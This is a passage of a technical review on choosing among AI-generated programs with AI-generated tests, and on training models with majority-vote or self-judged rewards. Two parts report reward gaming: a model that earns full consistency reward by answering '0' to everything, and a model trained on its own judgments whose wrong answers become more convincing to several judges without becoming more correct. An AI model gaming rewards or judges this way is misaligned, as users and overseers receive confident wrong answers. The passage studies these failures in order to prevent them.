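The last two rows assume that the model keeps writing tests in the same proportions. The tests are right equally often in both columns, but with a hundred tests, MaxPass nearly always picks the intended program in one column and nearly always picks a wrong one in the other. Whether generated tests are safe to rely on therefore depends both on how accurate they are and on whether the wrong tests agree with the wrong programs.

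CodeT picks the group with the most programs in both columns because it counts programs as well as tests passed, while μ describes only the number of tests passed. Chen and colleagues worked out when CodeT picks a wrong group as the number of programs grows and the tests stay fixed. This happens if the wrong group's share of programs, multiplied by the number of tests its programs pass, exceeds the same product for the correct group. With scattered wrong tests, the products in the example are 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 for the wrong group and 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 for the correct one. Sampling more programs would make this wrong choice more certain too.

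*UCoder* (2025) relies on the same assumption as CodeT, that wrong programs are too varied to form large groups. But *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) describes a programming problem on which GPT-4o wrote a correct program with probability 0.07 and a program with one particular wrong behaviour with probability 0.23. With enough samples, the largest group would almost certainly be wrong. CodeT would also choose that group if its programs passed at least a third as many tests as the correct ones.

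### Test accuracy in practice

Low test accuracy often does little harm. Before Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, only 27.8% of the tests it wrote for problems from LiveBench, a general benchmark, were correct. Using 16 of these tests to choose among 16 programs still raised the share of problems solved from 36.4% to 51.7%. If most of the wrong tests had agreed with wrong programs, selection would have lowered that share.

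Wang and colleagues also report the other two probabilities for two trained versions of a tester. The first had p₀₁ = 42.2% and p₀₀ = 14.7%, so μ is positive if more than 20% of its tests are correct. The second had p₀₁ = 36.5% and p₀₀ = 9.1%, which lowers the threshold to 13%.

Chen and colleagues measured similar values for CodeGen, an older model, on HumanEval. About 30% of its tests were correct, and its wrong programs passed about 40% of the correct tests and 10% of the wrong tests. This gives μ = 0.3 × 0.6 − 0.7 × 0.1 = +0.11. Yet on the problems where CodeGen wrote both correct and wrong programs, MaxPass chose a correct one 28.6% of the time, compared with 32.5% for a random choice.

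Part of the explanation is that μ compares the correct program with one wrong program, while MaxPass has to choose it over every wrong program. With 100 programs per problem, a few wrong ones may pass many tests by luck. Chen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the accuracy of MaxPass falls towards zero as the number of wrong programs grows and the tests stay the same.

Some tasks can also have a negative μ even when the average is positive. For example, a mean of +0.11 could come from eight tasks with μ = +0.2 and two with μ = −0.25. Extra tests would then improve the choice of program on the first eight tasks but worsen it on the other two. Ambiguous tasks, one of the exceptions that Wang and colleagues name, are the most likely to have a negative μ.

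### B4, a Bayesian selector

MaxPass and CodeT are rules of thumb. Chen and colleagues asked what the best rule would be, given a probability model of how the passing matrix arises. The result is B4, a selector named after the four Beta functions in its formula.

The model has four unknown parameters. Two are the probability that a program is correct and the probability that a test is correct. A correct program passes exactly the correct tests. The other two parameters describe wrong programs, which pass each correct test with probability p₀₁ and each wrong test with probability p₀₀, as in the analysis by Wang and colleagues.

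This requires three assumptions: all correct programs pass the same tests, the correctness of each program or test is independent of the others, and whether a program passes a test depends only on whether the program and the test are correct. The third assumption means that two wrong programs have no tendency to pass the same tests.

B4 groups programs that pass the same tests and considers, for each group, the hypothesis that its members are correct and all other programs are wrong. Each hypothesis also determines which tests are correct, namely the ones that the group passes. The remaining entries in the matrix then show how often the supposedly wrong programs passed tests of each kind. Bayes' rule combines the probability of those entries with prior beliefs about the four parameters, and gives each group the score

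B(n₁ + 1, N₁ − n₁ + 1) · B(n₀ + 1, N₀ − n₀ + β) · B(x + α, N − x + 1) · B(y + α, M − y + 1).

Here B(a, b) is the Beta function, the integral of tᵃ⁻¹(1 − t)ᵇ⁻¹ from 0 to 1. The group contains x of the N programs and passes y of the M tests. The other programs pass n₁ of their N₁ runs on tests assumed correct and n₀ of their N₀ runs on tests assumed wrong. A large α favours large groups, much as CodeT does, while a large β favours hypotheses in which wrong programs rarely pass wrong tests.

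Chen and colleagues chose a large β because a wrong program can pass a wrong test only by matching that test's particular mistake, which they expected to be rare. They checked this on HumanEval with five models and found that p₀₀ was close to zero for most problems. In the main experiments, they set α to 1,000 and β to between 10,000 and 1,000,000. The prior mean of p₀₀ is 1/(1 + β), so even the smallest β implies an average of about 0.01%, a thousandth of the 10% measured for CodeGen.

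Applying the formula to the ten-program example, with α = 1,000 and β = 10,000, shows how this prior can help or harm:

| | Wrong tests follow the largest-number reading | Wrong tests match no program |
|---|---|---|
| Passes on wrong tests, if the largest number is intended | 6 of 8 | 6 of 24 |
| Passes on wrong tests, if the largest integer is intended | 24 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| B4 picks | largest number | largest integer |

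B4 finds the intended group when no program passes the wrong tests, while CodeT does not. If the wrong tests instead follow the misreading, the intended group can be correct only if wrong programs passed wrong tests 24 times. Each such pass is extremely unlikely under B4's prior, so B4 chooses the largest-number group by an enormous margin.

On real programs, B4 scored 6% to 12% higher than CodeT on average, in relative terms. The gain was greatest on the hardest problems in APPS, where B4 raised the share of correct choices from 16% to as much as 24%. These comparisons exclude problems for which every program was wrong, since no selector could succeed there. They therefore exclude detrimental collapse and measure only how well B4 chooses when a correct program is available.

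### What the assumptions leave out

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that similar mistakes can make the results of two wrong programs depend on each other and leave this for future research. The effect is large in the example. On average, the seven wrong programs pass 4/7 of the correct tests and 6/7 of the wrong ones. If each result were independent, a wrong program would have about a 1% chance of passing exactly the eight tests that fit the largest-number reading. Six of the seven do so because they share that reading.

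They also note that if a model misreads a problem, its wrong tests may match what its wrong programs do, which raises p₀₀ and makes the prior less suitable. They argue that the prior's benefits greatly outweigh this limitation, and their average results support this on the benchmarks they used. The prior could still lead to worse choices on the tasks a model misreads, even if it improves the average.

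Elsewhere in the paper, they suggest using a larger β when misreading is more frequent. Under their formula, β should be smaller in that case, because a larger β moves the prior for p₀₀ closer to zero. A smaller β would make agreement between wrong programs and wrong tests more likely a priori, but it would also weaken the prior that helps when wrong tests are scattered. With α and β both set to 10, as in one of the paper's worked examples, B4 picks the largest-number group in both versions of the ten-program example.

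The assumption that correct programs all pass the same tests can also fail. *When Exact Inference Changes Code Selection* (Cai, 2026) examines 1,345 passing matrices from a public archive, each with 16 programs. In 156 of them, two programs that passed all the available ground-truth tests differed on the generated tests. Some of those programs may have been wrong, because the archive often held results for only some of the ground-truth tests. Others may differ on a convention that the ground-truth tests do not check.

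### Calculating the probabilities more exactly

B4's formula takes a shortcut that might seem to cause some of its errors. It treats each group as entirely correct or entirely wrong, and looks for the most probable assignment of correctness to all programs and tests at once. But a user who receives one program cares about the probability that this program is correct. That probability is the sum of the probabilities of every assignment in which the program is correct, including those in which other members of its group are wrong.

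The two calculations can choose different programs. Cai gives an example with four programs and two tests. One program passes neither test, two pass only the second, and one passes both. With a uniform prior for every parameter, the most probable single assignment makes just one program correct, either the one that passes both tests or the one that passes neither. But each of the two programs that pass only the second test has a higher total probability of being correct, so an exact calculation would pick one of them.

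Cai derived a formula for the exact probability and applied it to existing passing matrices, using B4's three standard settings:

| Matrices | Comparisons | Choices that changed |
|---|---|---|
| 807 from earlier code-selection studies | 2,421 | 0 |
| 1,345 from the public archive | 4,035 | 0 |

Choices changed only under priors much weaker than the standard ones. Across a grid of 80 priors, the choice changed in 85 of 107,600 comparisons on the archive matrices. According to the available ground-truth tests, four of these changes increased the chance of choosing a correct program, five reduced it and 76 made no difference. No selector could have succeeded on 774 of the 1,345 matrices, because none of their programs passed all the available tests.

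Switching to a different selector can matter more than using a more exact version of B4. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (Menet, Hersche and colleagues, 2026) compared B4 with a form of MaxPass that averages each program's pass rate over ten sets of generated tests. Given programs from the large open model Qwen3-235B, MaxPass chose a correct program for 35.4% of the problems in BigCodeBenchHard, the hardest part of BigCodeBench, while B4 did so for 33.2%. On a set of quantum programming problems, the figures were 63.2% and 60.6%, and on LeetCode problems both were about 25%.

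### The same matrix under two readings

No selector that uses only the passing matrix can solve the problem completely, because the same matrix can arise whichever programs are correct. Cai proves this with two imagined worlds, each with two tests and any number of programs. In one version of the example, the numbers are approximately as follows:

| | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Correct tests | both | neither |
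| Correct programs | 96% | 1% |
| Chance that a wrong program passes a given test | 50% | 99% |
| Programs that pass both tests | 97% | 97% |
| Programs that pass only the first test | 1% | 1% |
| Programs that pass only the second test | 1% | 1% |
| Programs that pass neither test | 1% | 1% |
| Right choice | a program that passes both | a program that passes neither |

Each possible matrix has the same probability in both worlds, so the matrix gives a selector no evidence about which world it is in. A selector that always picks a program that passes both tests is correct about 99% of the time in the first world and never in the second. Cai proves that any selector's success rates in the two worlds add up to at most 99%. A selector can therefore guarantee a success rate of just under 50% at best across both worlds, and with many programs it can reach that rate by choosing between the two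 kinds of program at random with equal probability.

A selector can do better if one world is more plausible than the other. B4's standard prior gives the second world much less weight, because wrong programs there pass wrong tests 99% of the time. That rate would be very strange if the mistakes were unrelated, but it is expected when the programs and tests share a misreading.

The second world has hardly any correct programs and no correct tests, but an ambiguous task leads to the same conclusion without such extreme numbers. Suppose two users submit the description of MBPP/294, and one wants the largest number while the other wants the largest integer. The model receives the same text from both, so it is equally likely to write any given program or test for either user. If it produces the ten programs and ten tests from the earlier example for both, their matrices are identical. Any fixed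 selector then returns the same program to both users, and that program is wrong for at least one of them.

More samples do not help here, because they come from the same description. They give a more precise estimate of how often the model follows each reading, but they do not show which reading a particular user wants. Inspecting the programs as well as the matrix does not help either, because the programs, like the matrix, are the same for both users.

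Agreement can still be a good basis for a guess. If nine out of ten people who submit this description want the largest number, a selector that always picks that reading is right nine times out of ten. But agreement favours that reading only if it is also the one the model produces most often. The passing matrix cannot show whether the model's most common reading matches what most users intend, although experience with earlier users might.

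*Who Verifies the Builder?* compares a fresh session with a different model as ways to make tests more independent. It tested whether different sets of tests could detect 46 faults planted in three small services. A tester in a fresh session detected more of the faults than the coding agent's own tests did, and using a model from another provider brought no further improvement. These experiments do not measure shared misreading, because the coding agents' programs were correct. The fresh session helped with incomplete tests, which can occur even when the agent has fully understood the specification.

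### Revising the programs and tests

A coding assistant can also use test results to revise its work. Menet and colleagues had models write a set of tests and a program, run the program on the tests, summarise the results and use the summary to write new versions of both. They repeated this for ten rounds.

Their theory divides the value of a program into two parts. One is visible from running it on the generated tests. The other is hidden, and corrects for the difference between passing those tests and doing what the user intended. Let regret be the expected shortfall from the best possible result, added up over T rounds. Under their assumptions,

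regret ≤ b√(TΓ) + TΔ,

where b is a constant, Γ measures how much uncertainty about the visible part the model encounters over the rounds, and Δ is the loss that would remain even if the model knew every possible test result. If Γ stays bounded, the first term, divided by the number of rounds, shrinks towards zero. The second remains Δ per round however many tests the model runs. Menet and colleagues attribute this remainder to ambiguity in the task description.

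To estimate Δ, they compared ten rounds with the model's own tests to ten rounds with the ground-truth tests. These are the results for Qwen3-235B:

| | BigCodeBenchHard | Quantum programming | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct in the first round, own tests (%) | 33.4 | 53.0 | 24.7 |
| Correct in the tenth round, own tests (%) | 33.1 | 56.2 | 72.1 |
| Correct in the tenth round, ground-truth tests (%) | 63.8 | 72.3 | 72.1 |
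| Estimated Δ (percentage points) | 30.7 | 16.1 | about 0 |
| Agreement between programs, fourth round (%) | 56.4 | 77.5 | 75.3 |
| Agreement between programs, tenth round (%) | 72.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 |

The LeetCode descriptions usually include worked examples, and on those problems the model's own tests were as useful as the ground-truth tests. The other two benchmarks lack such examples. When the researchers added more detailed descriptions and examples to the quantum problems, the improvement over ten rounds rose from 3.2 to 7.1 percentage points, which supports their explanation.

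Ambiguity probably accounts for only part of the estimated Δ, though. The ground-truth tests give the model some of the correct outputs, which helps when outputs are hard to work out, even if the task is clear. Δ also depends on how well the model writes tests. GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.1 improved very little with their own tests, even on LeetCode, where the descriptions are clear enough for Qwen3-235B to do well.

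Agreement between programs from nearby rounds rose on all three benchmarks. On LeetCode, many more programs also became correct. On BigCodeBenchHard, agreement rose by more than 16 points between the fourth and tenth rounds, but the share of correct programs was no higher at the end than at the start. The rise in agreement is expected because later programs build on summaries of earlier ones. A user who could see only the agreement would have had equal reason to be confident in the programs on both benchmarks.

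Menet and colleagues propose using disagreement between these programs to estimate Δ when there are no ground-truth tests, so that an assistant can decide when to ask the user for clarification. Their estimate is one minus the rate of agreement. The estimates were 27.1 points for BigCodeBenchHard and 11.7 for the quantum problems, fairly close to the measured gaps. But the derivation assumes that the probability the model assigns to each behaviour matches the true probability that it is the intended one. Under detrimental collapse, the programs all agree, so the estimate is zero.

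## How rewarding agreement strengthens the commonest reading

If training rewards agreement, the model becomes more likely to write programs like the rewarded ones. The next round of rewards depends on the new mix of programs, so a reading that starts out slightly more common than the others can become much more common.

### A small model of training

This invented example leaves out most of what happens in real training. Suppose a description has two readings, and a share q of the model's programs and the same share of its tests follow the wrong one. The example uses only tests that separate the readings, such as a test for MBPP/294 in which the largest number is a decimal. A program passes such a test only if both follow the same reading, so a wrong program passes with probability q and a right one with probability 1 − q, and these probabilities are their average rewards.

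In each round, training multiplies the probability of each kind of program by e raised to its average reward, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Tests earn rewards for agreeing with programs and change in the same way. The odds of the wrong reading are q/(1 − q), and the logarithm of these odds grows by the difference between the two rewards:

log(q′/(1 − q′)) = log(q/(1 − q)) + (2q − 1),

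where q′ is the share after the round. If q is 0.60, the log-odds are log 1.5 ≈ 0.41. The first round adds 0.20, which gives 0.61 and a new share of about 0.65. The second round adds 0.29, because the wrong reading now has a larger lead.

| Round | Share following the wrong reading | Chance that a program and a test agree | Share of correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
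| 1 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.07 |

The third column is q² + (1 − q)², which is also the average reward. It rises in every round while correctness falls.

If q starts at 0.40 instead, the same rule improves the model. The wrong reading's share falls to 0.07 in five rounds, and correctness rises from 0.60 to 0.93. The agreement column is identical in both cases, so someone watching only the average reward could not tell whether the model was improving or getting worse.

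Training also makes disagreement between the programs rarer, so a misreading is harder to detect. At the start, ten programs nearly always disagree, and the chance that they all follow the wrong reading is 0.60¹⁰, or about 0.6%. After five rounds, that chance is about 50%, so detrimental collapse occurs on this task about half the time.

### The tipping point

At q = 0.5, both kinds of program earn the same reward and nothing changes, but any small lead grows. A wrong reading that starts at 0.51 exceeds 0.60 within six rounds. On these tests, 2q − 1 equals −μ, so training improves the model under the same condition under which adding tests improves MaxPass.

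The tipping point is at one half because the example has only two readings. If three readings have shares of 40%, 30% and 30%, the first gets the highest reward and its share grows, although most programs don't follow it. Similarly, if 30% of programs are correct and the other 70% are split evenly among seven wrong readings, the correct reading gets the highest reward even though most programs are wrong.

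Other simplifications affect how fast the wrong reading spreads. The illustration leaves out tests that fit both readings, which would reward all programs equally and so reduce the difference in reward between the readings. If the tests stay fixed at a wrong share of 0.60 while only the programs change, the wrong share of programs reaches 0.80 after five rounds instead of 0.93. The illustration also has no separate selector, so it cannot show selector drift, the loss of accuracy in a fixed selector as the coder and tester change.

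The illustration treats each task separately, which is its most important simplification. A real model uses the same parameters for every task, so what it learns from one can improve or worsen its answers to another. This explains some results that the illustration would not predict.

### Majority votes as rewards

Most published work on rewarding agreement uses a simpler scheme. The model answers a question many times, the most common answer becomes the label, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 otherwise.

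Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) prove in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that, as training with this reward proceeds, the probability of the answer the model was initially most likely to give to a question converges to 1. They call this model collapse. If that answer is wrong, the model ends up giving it every time and earning the full reward.

Majority voting shows the same tendency as the illustration, but it acts faster because only the most common answer is rewarded. If two answers have shares of 0.60 and 0.40, and there are enough samples to settle the vote, the more common answer earns 1 and the other earns 0. Under the same training rule, the log-odds of the more common answer then grow by 1 in each round, so its share rises from 0.60 to 0.80 after one round and 0.92 after two.

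The proposition is an idealisation. With few samples, a close vote may go to an answer other than y\*. The training objective also subtracts a penalty, with weight λ, for moving away from the starting model. If y\* starts with probability p and always wins the vote, the best possible trade-off gives it probability

p / (p + (1 − p)e^(−1/λ)),

which is slightly below 1. The weight in the experiments was 0.0001, though, so the difference is far too small to matter.

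A model can also earn this reward without using the question. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "0" to every mathematics problem. Its answers all agree, so each one earns the full reward.

In their experiments with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, training on majority votes eventually led to a collapse in performance, but it can evidently help for a while. In their comparison of methods, it raised the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, from 63.6% to 67.8%. Training with the correct answers gave scores between 66.8% and 67.6%.

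### Gains from test-time reinforcement learning

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced the best-known version of this method, test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on a benchmark's questions without their answers. For each question, they sampled 64 answers, used the most common one as the label, and trained on 32 of the 64.

Training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. Its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. The other five models in the main comparison improved on every benchmark. Training on one benchmark also raised scores on others, so the model did more than settle on answers to particular questions. In *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Huang and Li, 2026), two small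 models also improved on almost all the benchmarks not used to train them.

A model trained on majority-vote labels can become more accurate than its own starting majority vote, even though that vote supplies the first labels. Zuo and colleagues trained a smaller version of the model on AMC, another set of competition problems. Afterwards, its single answers were more accurate than the starting version's majority vote by over 20 percentage points. The labels must have improved during training, whereas in the illustration they cannot improve for a task already past the tipping point. A likely reason is that the model learned from other questions.

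Some of the largest gains from rewarding agreement may come from skills that ordinary training would also have provided. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 32.7% to 73.0% on MATH-500 when trained this way. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the version its developers had already trained to follow instructions scored 73.2% before training with this reward and 77.9% after. The two studies sampled answers with different settings, but that is unlikely to explain a 40-point difference in starting scores.

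### Wrong labels and correct rewards

Most rewards can be correct even when most majority labels are wrong. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME 2024, only 37% of its labels were right, but 92% of its rewards were the same as the true answers would have given. A wrong answer should earn 0, and it still does under a wrong label if the two differ. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit".

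This depends on the wrong answers being scattered. On these problems, the model's most common answer made up only 16.6% of its answers on average. Suppose that, of 64 answers, ten share one wrong value, four are correct, and the other fifty are wrong in various ways. The ten win the vote, so they wrongly earn a reward of 1 and the four correct answers wrongly earn 0. But the other fifty correctly earn 0, so 78% of the rewards are right.

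A wrong label does much more harm when a programming task has two readings. If 38 of 64 programs follow the wrong reading and 26 follow the right one, a majority vote on an input where the two readings give different outputs rewards the 38 and not the 26, so all 64 programs get the wrong reward.

Reward accuracy also overstates how useful the rewards are in the first case. Every reward of 1 went to the same wrong answer, and the correct rewards were all zeros for answers the model rarely gave. Training on that question would still make the wrong answer more common. The zeros may be more useful for improving the model's general habits, for example by discouraging unfinished or badly formatted answers, but the accuracy figure alone does not show this.

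Training on harder problems gave smaller gains. When Zuo and colleagues divided MATH-500 by difficulty and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each part separately, the score rose from 25.9% to 71.2% on the easiest problems and from 22.3% to 39.2% on the hardest. They attribute the smaller gain on the hardest problems to the model's lack of prior knowledge. Poor settings, such as an unsuitable sampling temperature, could also make training fail.

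### Problems that got worse

A model's average accuracy can rise while it gets worse at some questions. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) followed individual problems through training, across three models and four mathematics benchmarks. They used 64 answers per problem and compared how often the answers to each problem were correct at the start and end of training.

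On two of the benchmarks, the three models could already solve 44.5% of the problems reliably. They learned to solve another 0.7% and got worse at 21.6%. The average improved mostly because the models gave the right answer more consistently to problems they could already solve, which is still useful to someone who samples only one answer.

The results on MATH-500 differed greatly between models:

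| Model | Problems that got worse (%) | Problems newly learned (%) | Score before training (%) | Score after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 53.8 | 0.2 | 43.9 | 52.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.8 | 0.6 | 77.2 | 81.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 52.9 | 89.1 |

Qwen3-4B's majority vote was already right on most problems, so the model got worse at very few. For such a model, rewarding the majority mainly removes occasional errors.

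The "extinction window" is the early period in which the correct answer still sometimes wins the vote. Among the MATH-500 problems that Llama ended up getting wrong, the correct answer won about 58% of the votes at first and almost none by the last third of training. Lin and colleagues report that the model rarely recovers once a wrong answer exceeds half of the samples, which fits the tipping point in the illustration. Some of the decline in correct votes comes from selecting only problems that Llama ended up getting wrong, so the better evidence is that so few problems went from wrong to correct.

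For Llama, the 53.8% figure is an unreliable estimate of how many problems training harmed. On those problems, the share of correct answers fell by 0.63 on average, which would by itself lower the overall score by about 34 percentage points. No large group of problems improved, yet the overall score rose by 8 points. The two measurements therefore cannot describe the same answers over the same period.

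Lin and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that can be measured without knowing the correct answers. They tracked the flip rate, which is how often a problem's most common answer changes between training steps. It rose early in training and then fell as the answers settled. Llama's accuracy on MATH-500 was 41.1% in the unstable period and 3.3% after the flip rate had fallen. The flip rate also falls when a model settles on the right answer, so a low rate alone does not show that the model has settled on a wrong one.

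Their method, TTRL-Guard, reduces rewards while answers are still changing, gives small rewards to common minority answers, and skips some updates on problems whose answers competed and then settled. This gives correct minority answers more time to become the majority. The method raised the average score over the four benchmarks from 24.1% to 29.2% for Llama, from 42.3% to 45.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 57.6% to 59.7% for Qwen3-4B. If a wrong answer dominates from the start, the method has little to preserve.

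### When more votes help

Eckhardt and Lee argue that extra voters help only where most of them are right, and their argument also applies to majority labels. Wang and colleagues separate two sources of error in these labels. The model's most likely answer may be wrong, or a limited sample may happen to favor a different answer.

The analysis covers questions with two possible answers. Let ρ be the probability that one sampled answer is correct, and let m be the number of samples. If ρ is at least γ above one half, the majority vote is wrong with probability at most e^(−2mγ²), which shrinks quickly as m grows. If ρ is at least γ below one half, the vote is wrong with probability at least 1 − e^(−2mγ²), which approaches 1 as m grows.

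If a model is right 40% of the time, as at the start of the illustration, the vote is wrong about 88% of the time with 33 samples and 95% with 65. Wang and colleagues add that one generally cannot detect this kind of error without outside evidence.

They then ran test-time reinforcement learning with five small models on six benchmarks. They reported the score at the end of training instead of the best score along the way, since a user without correct answers would not know when to stop. The table compares the final scores with those before training:

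| Model | Benchmarks with a higher score | Benchmarks with a lower score | Collapsed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Majority voting helped in 23 of 30 cases, although some of the gains were under one percentage point. The worst completed run lowered the smallest general model's score from 39.5% to 10.9% on a set of university-level mathematics questions. Rewarding a model for being certain of its answers was much less stable, and 11 of those 30 runs collapsed.

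Their own method makes more cautious updates when the vote is close, and it matched or beat the other methods in 24 of the 30 cases. They acknowledge that it addresses only the instability of small samples. When a wrong answer wins the vote by a wide margin, the method makes the less cautious update.

Du and colleagues change the reward instead. If seven answers agree on a wrong value and four on the right one, majority voting gives the four right answers no reward. Their method rewards each answer based on how common it is and how certain the model was when writing it. Averaged over five benchmarks, one model scored 44.2% with this method and 41.5% with majority voting, while another scored 50.6% and 48.6%.

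In the illustration, programs earn a reward in proportion to their answer's share. This still favours the most common answer and only slows the change. Du and colleagues therefore add a bonus for rare answers that the model gave with high certainty, which they observed were often correct. The bonus can let a correct minority answer catch up if the model is more certain of it than of the popular wrong one.

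### Longer training and different models

A short run may end before the damage appears. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models for longer on 1,024 problems and tested them on separate benchmarks. With majority-vote rewards, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra mathematical training, improved on both mathematics and science. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science at first but collapsed after 500 steps as its answers converged on a single output. Rewarding certainty led to collapse in every setting.

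Rahman and colleagues found no gains for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, unlike earlier studies. Zuo's team raised the model's MATH-500 score from 43.9% to 61.6%, and the studies by Lin and Wang also found gains. The length of training may partly explain the difference. The choice of questions may also matter, because the other three teams trained the model on the same questions they tested it on, while Rahman's team used different ones.

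Another of their experiments tested a form of the problem directly by replacing some of the correct labels with the wrong answer that the model gave most often. On mathematics and science, the Qwen models kept their gains even when 70% of the labels were wrong. Llama did worse once half of the labels were wrong, and so did Qwen on graph puzzles, which its earlier training had covered less.

The Qwen models did better than the illustration alone would suggest, but the labels were still right for 30% of the problems, and the gains were on separate benchmarks. The models may have become more likely to repeat the wrong answers on the affected training problems while they improved elsewhere. An average gain does little to help a user whose task is one of the misread ones.

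Rahman and colleagues also got majority-vote training to work for Llama by preparing the model first. They trained the base version on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on worked solutions with explicit reasoning. Majority-vote training then gave clear gains, but it failed if the second step included only final solutions. They conclude that such rewards help only once the model's reasoning supports its answers. The preparation may also have made correct answers more common before majority-vote training began, which would help for the reason shown in the illustration.

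These studies mostly use mathematics or science questions with single answers. A program, however, can be right on most inputs and wrong on a few, and tests can reward it for the part that works. A failed calculation can also produce almost any number, while an unclear task description may suggest only one natural wrong reading. The mathematics results are therefore better evidence for the general mechanism than for how often it would harm a coder.

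### When a model judges its own answers

A model can also supply rewards by reading an answer and judging whether it is correct. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3-4B this way on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and judged them without seeing the correct answers. Training then made it favour the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected.

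Zhou checked the results against the correct answers to 1,319 other questions. The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that were correct stayed at about 0.20. Among the wrong answers, the share accepted rose from 0.65 to 0.91. Three repetitions gave similar results.

When Zhou kept the original judge fixed, its acceptance of wrong answers still rose, from 0.65 to 0.89 on a smaller set of questions, so the increase was not simply due to the judge becoming more lenient. Rewarding correct answers instead, with everything else unchanged, did not increase the gap between acceptance and accuracy.

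Other judges shared the blind spot. Zhou gave the same model's answers to judges that had played no part in its training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training (%) | Wrong answers accepted after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48 | 57 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76 | 92 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59 | 83 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57 | 77 |

Requiring Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma to agree still let through 55% of the wrong answers in the most favourable repetition. When this stricter rule was used as the training reward, the model learned to produce answers that all three judges accepted, and the share of its wrong answers that passed rose from 41% to 73%.

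Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by having the model answer in a short format that suppressed its reasoning, which left many wrong answers for training to make more convincing. When the model could reason normally and was right more than three quarters of the time, the gap between acceptance and accuracy was only about 0.09 to 0.13. The effect also varied by chance, appearing in three of five runs with Gemma as both writer and judge.

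### From judges to tests

These failures differ from shared misreading. Qwen3-4B could solve 93% of the test questions when it reasoned for itself, so it accepted most of the wrong answers despite being able to find the right one. Seeing the answer misled it, much as seeing faulty code misleads a tester. When Zhou made the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the one given, it accepted only 1.2% of the wrong answers.

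That remedy assumes that the judge and the writer make different mistakes. A judge that misreads the question the same way as the writer will write down the same wrong answer and then accept it. Zhou notes that strongly correlated errors would weaken the protection. The same limit applies to a tester that works from the description alone.

Zhou also had models judge programs for LiveCodeBench problems without running them. Qwen3-1.7B accepted 44.5% of its own wrong programs. Even without training, selecting the program it rated highest out of 16 widened the gap between its acceptance rate and the true pass rate from 0.20 to 0.59, while the true pass rate hardly changed.

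These results involve a judge that reads answers without running tests, so applying them to code execution is an inference. Running tests should prevent much of what went wrong here, because a program has to return the expected output and can't pass just by looking convincing. But if the expected output follows the wrong reading of the task, a coder rewarded for passing the test would learn to return that output.

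## What joint training of coder and tester has shown

Researchers have trained coders and testers together, rewarding the coder either on ground-truth tests or only on generated tests. When the coder and tester misread a task in the same way, the error can raise the coder's reward if it depends only on generated tests, but does little to raise it if it depends on ground-truth tests.

### Rewards tied to ground-truth tests

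Wang and colleagues' method, CURE, trains one model as both coder and tester on about 4,500 competition problems. In each round, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests per problem. CURE needs no reference programs, but a program's reward is the number of ground-truth tests it passes. Generated tests do not affect that reward.

The tester's reward depends on ground-truth tests too. CURE counts a program as correct if it passes all of them. Let w be the number of wrong programs, and a the number of those that pass a given generated test. The test's reward is w − a if every correct program passes it, and −a otherwise.

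Suppose that 10 of the 16 programs for MBPP/294 return the largest number and 6 return the largest integer, as intended:

| Generated test | Wrong programs that pass | Correct programs that pass | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ["a", 3, 5], expected output 5 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| ["a", 3, 7.5, 5], expected output 7.5 | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| ["a", 3, 7.5, 5], expected output 5 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| ["a", 3, 7.5, 5], expected output 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

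The test that follows the misreading earns the lowest reward, although most of the programs pass it. Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler rule that gives a reward of 1 to any test that all correct programs pass. Under that rule, the weak test in the top row earns as much as the one that exposes the fault. Wrong programs passed more of the tests generated under the simpler rule, whether those tests were correct or incorrect.

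This protection is limited by what the ground-truth tests cover. If none of them contains a decimal number, CURE counts both kinds of program as correct.

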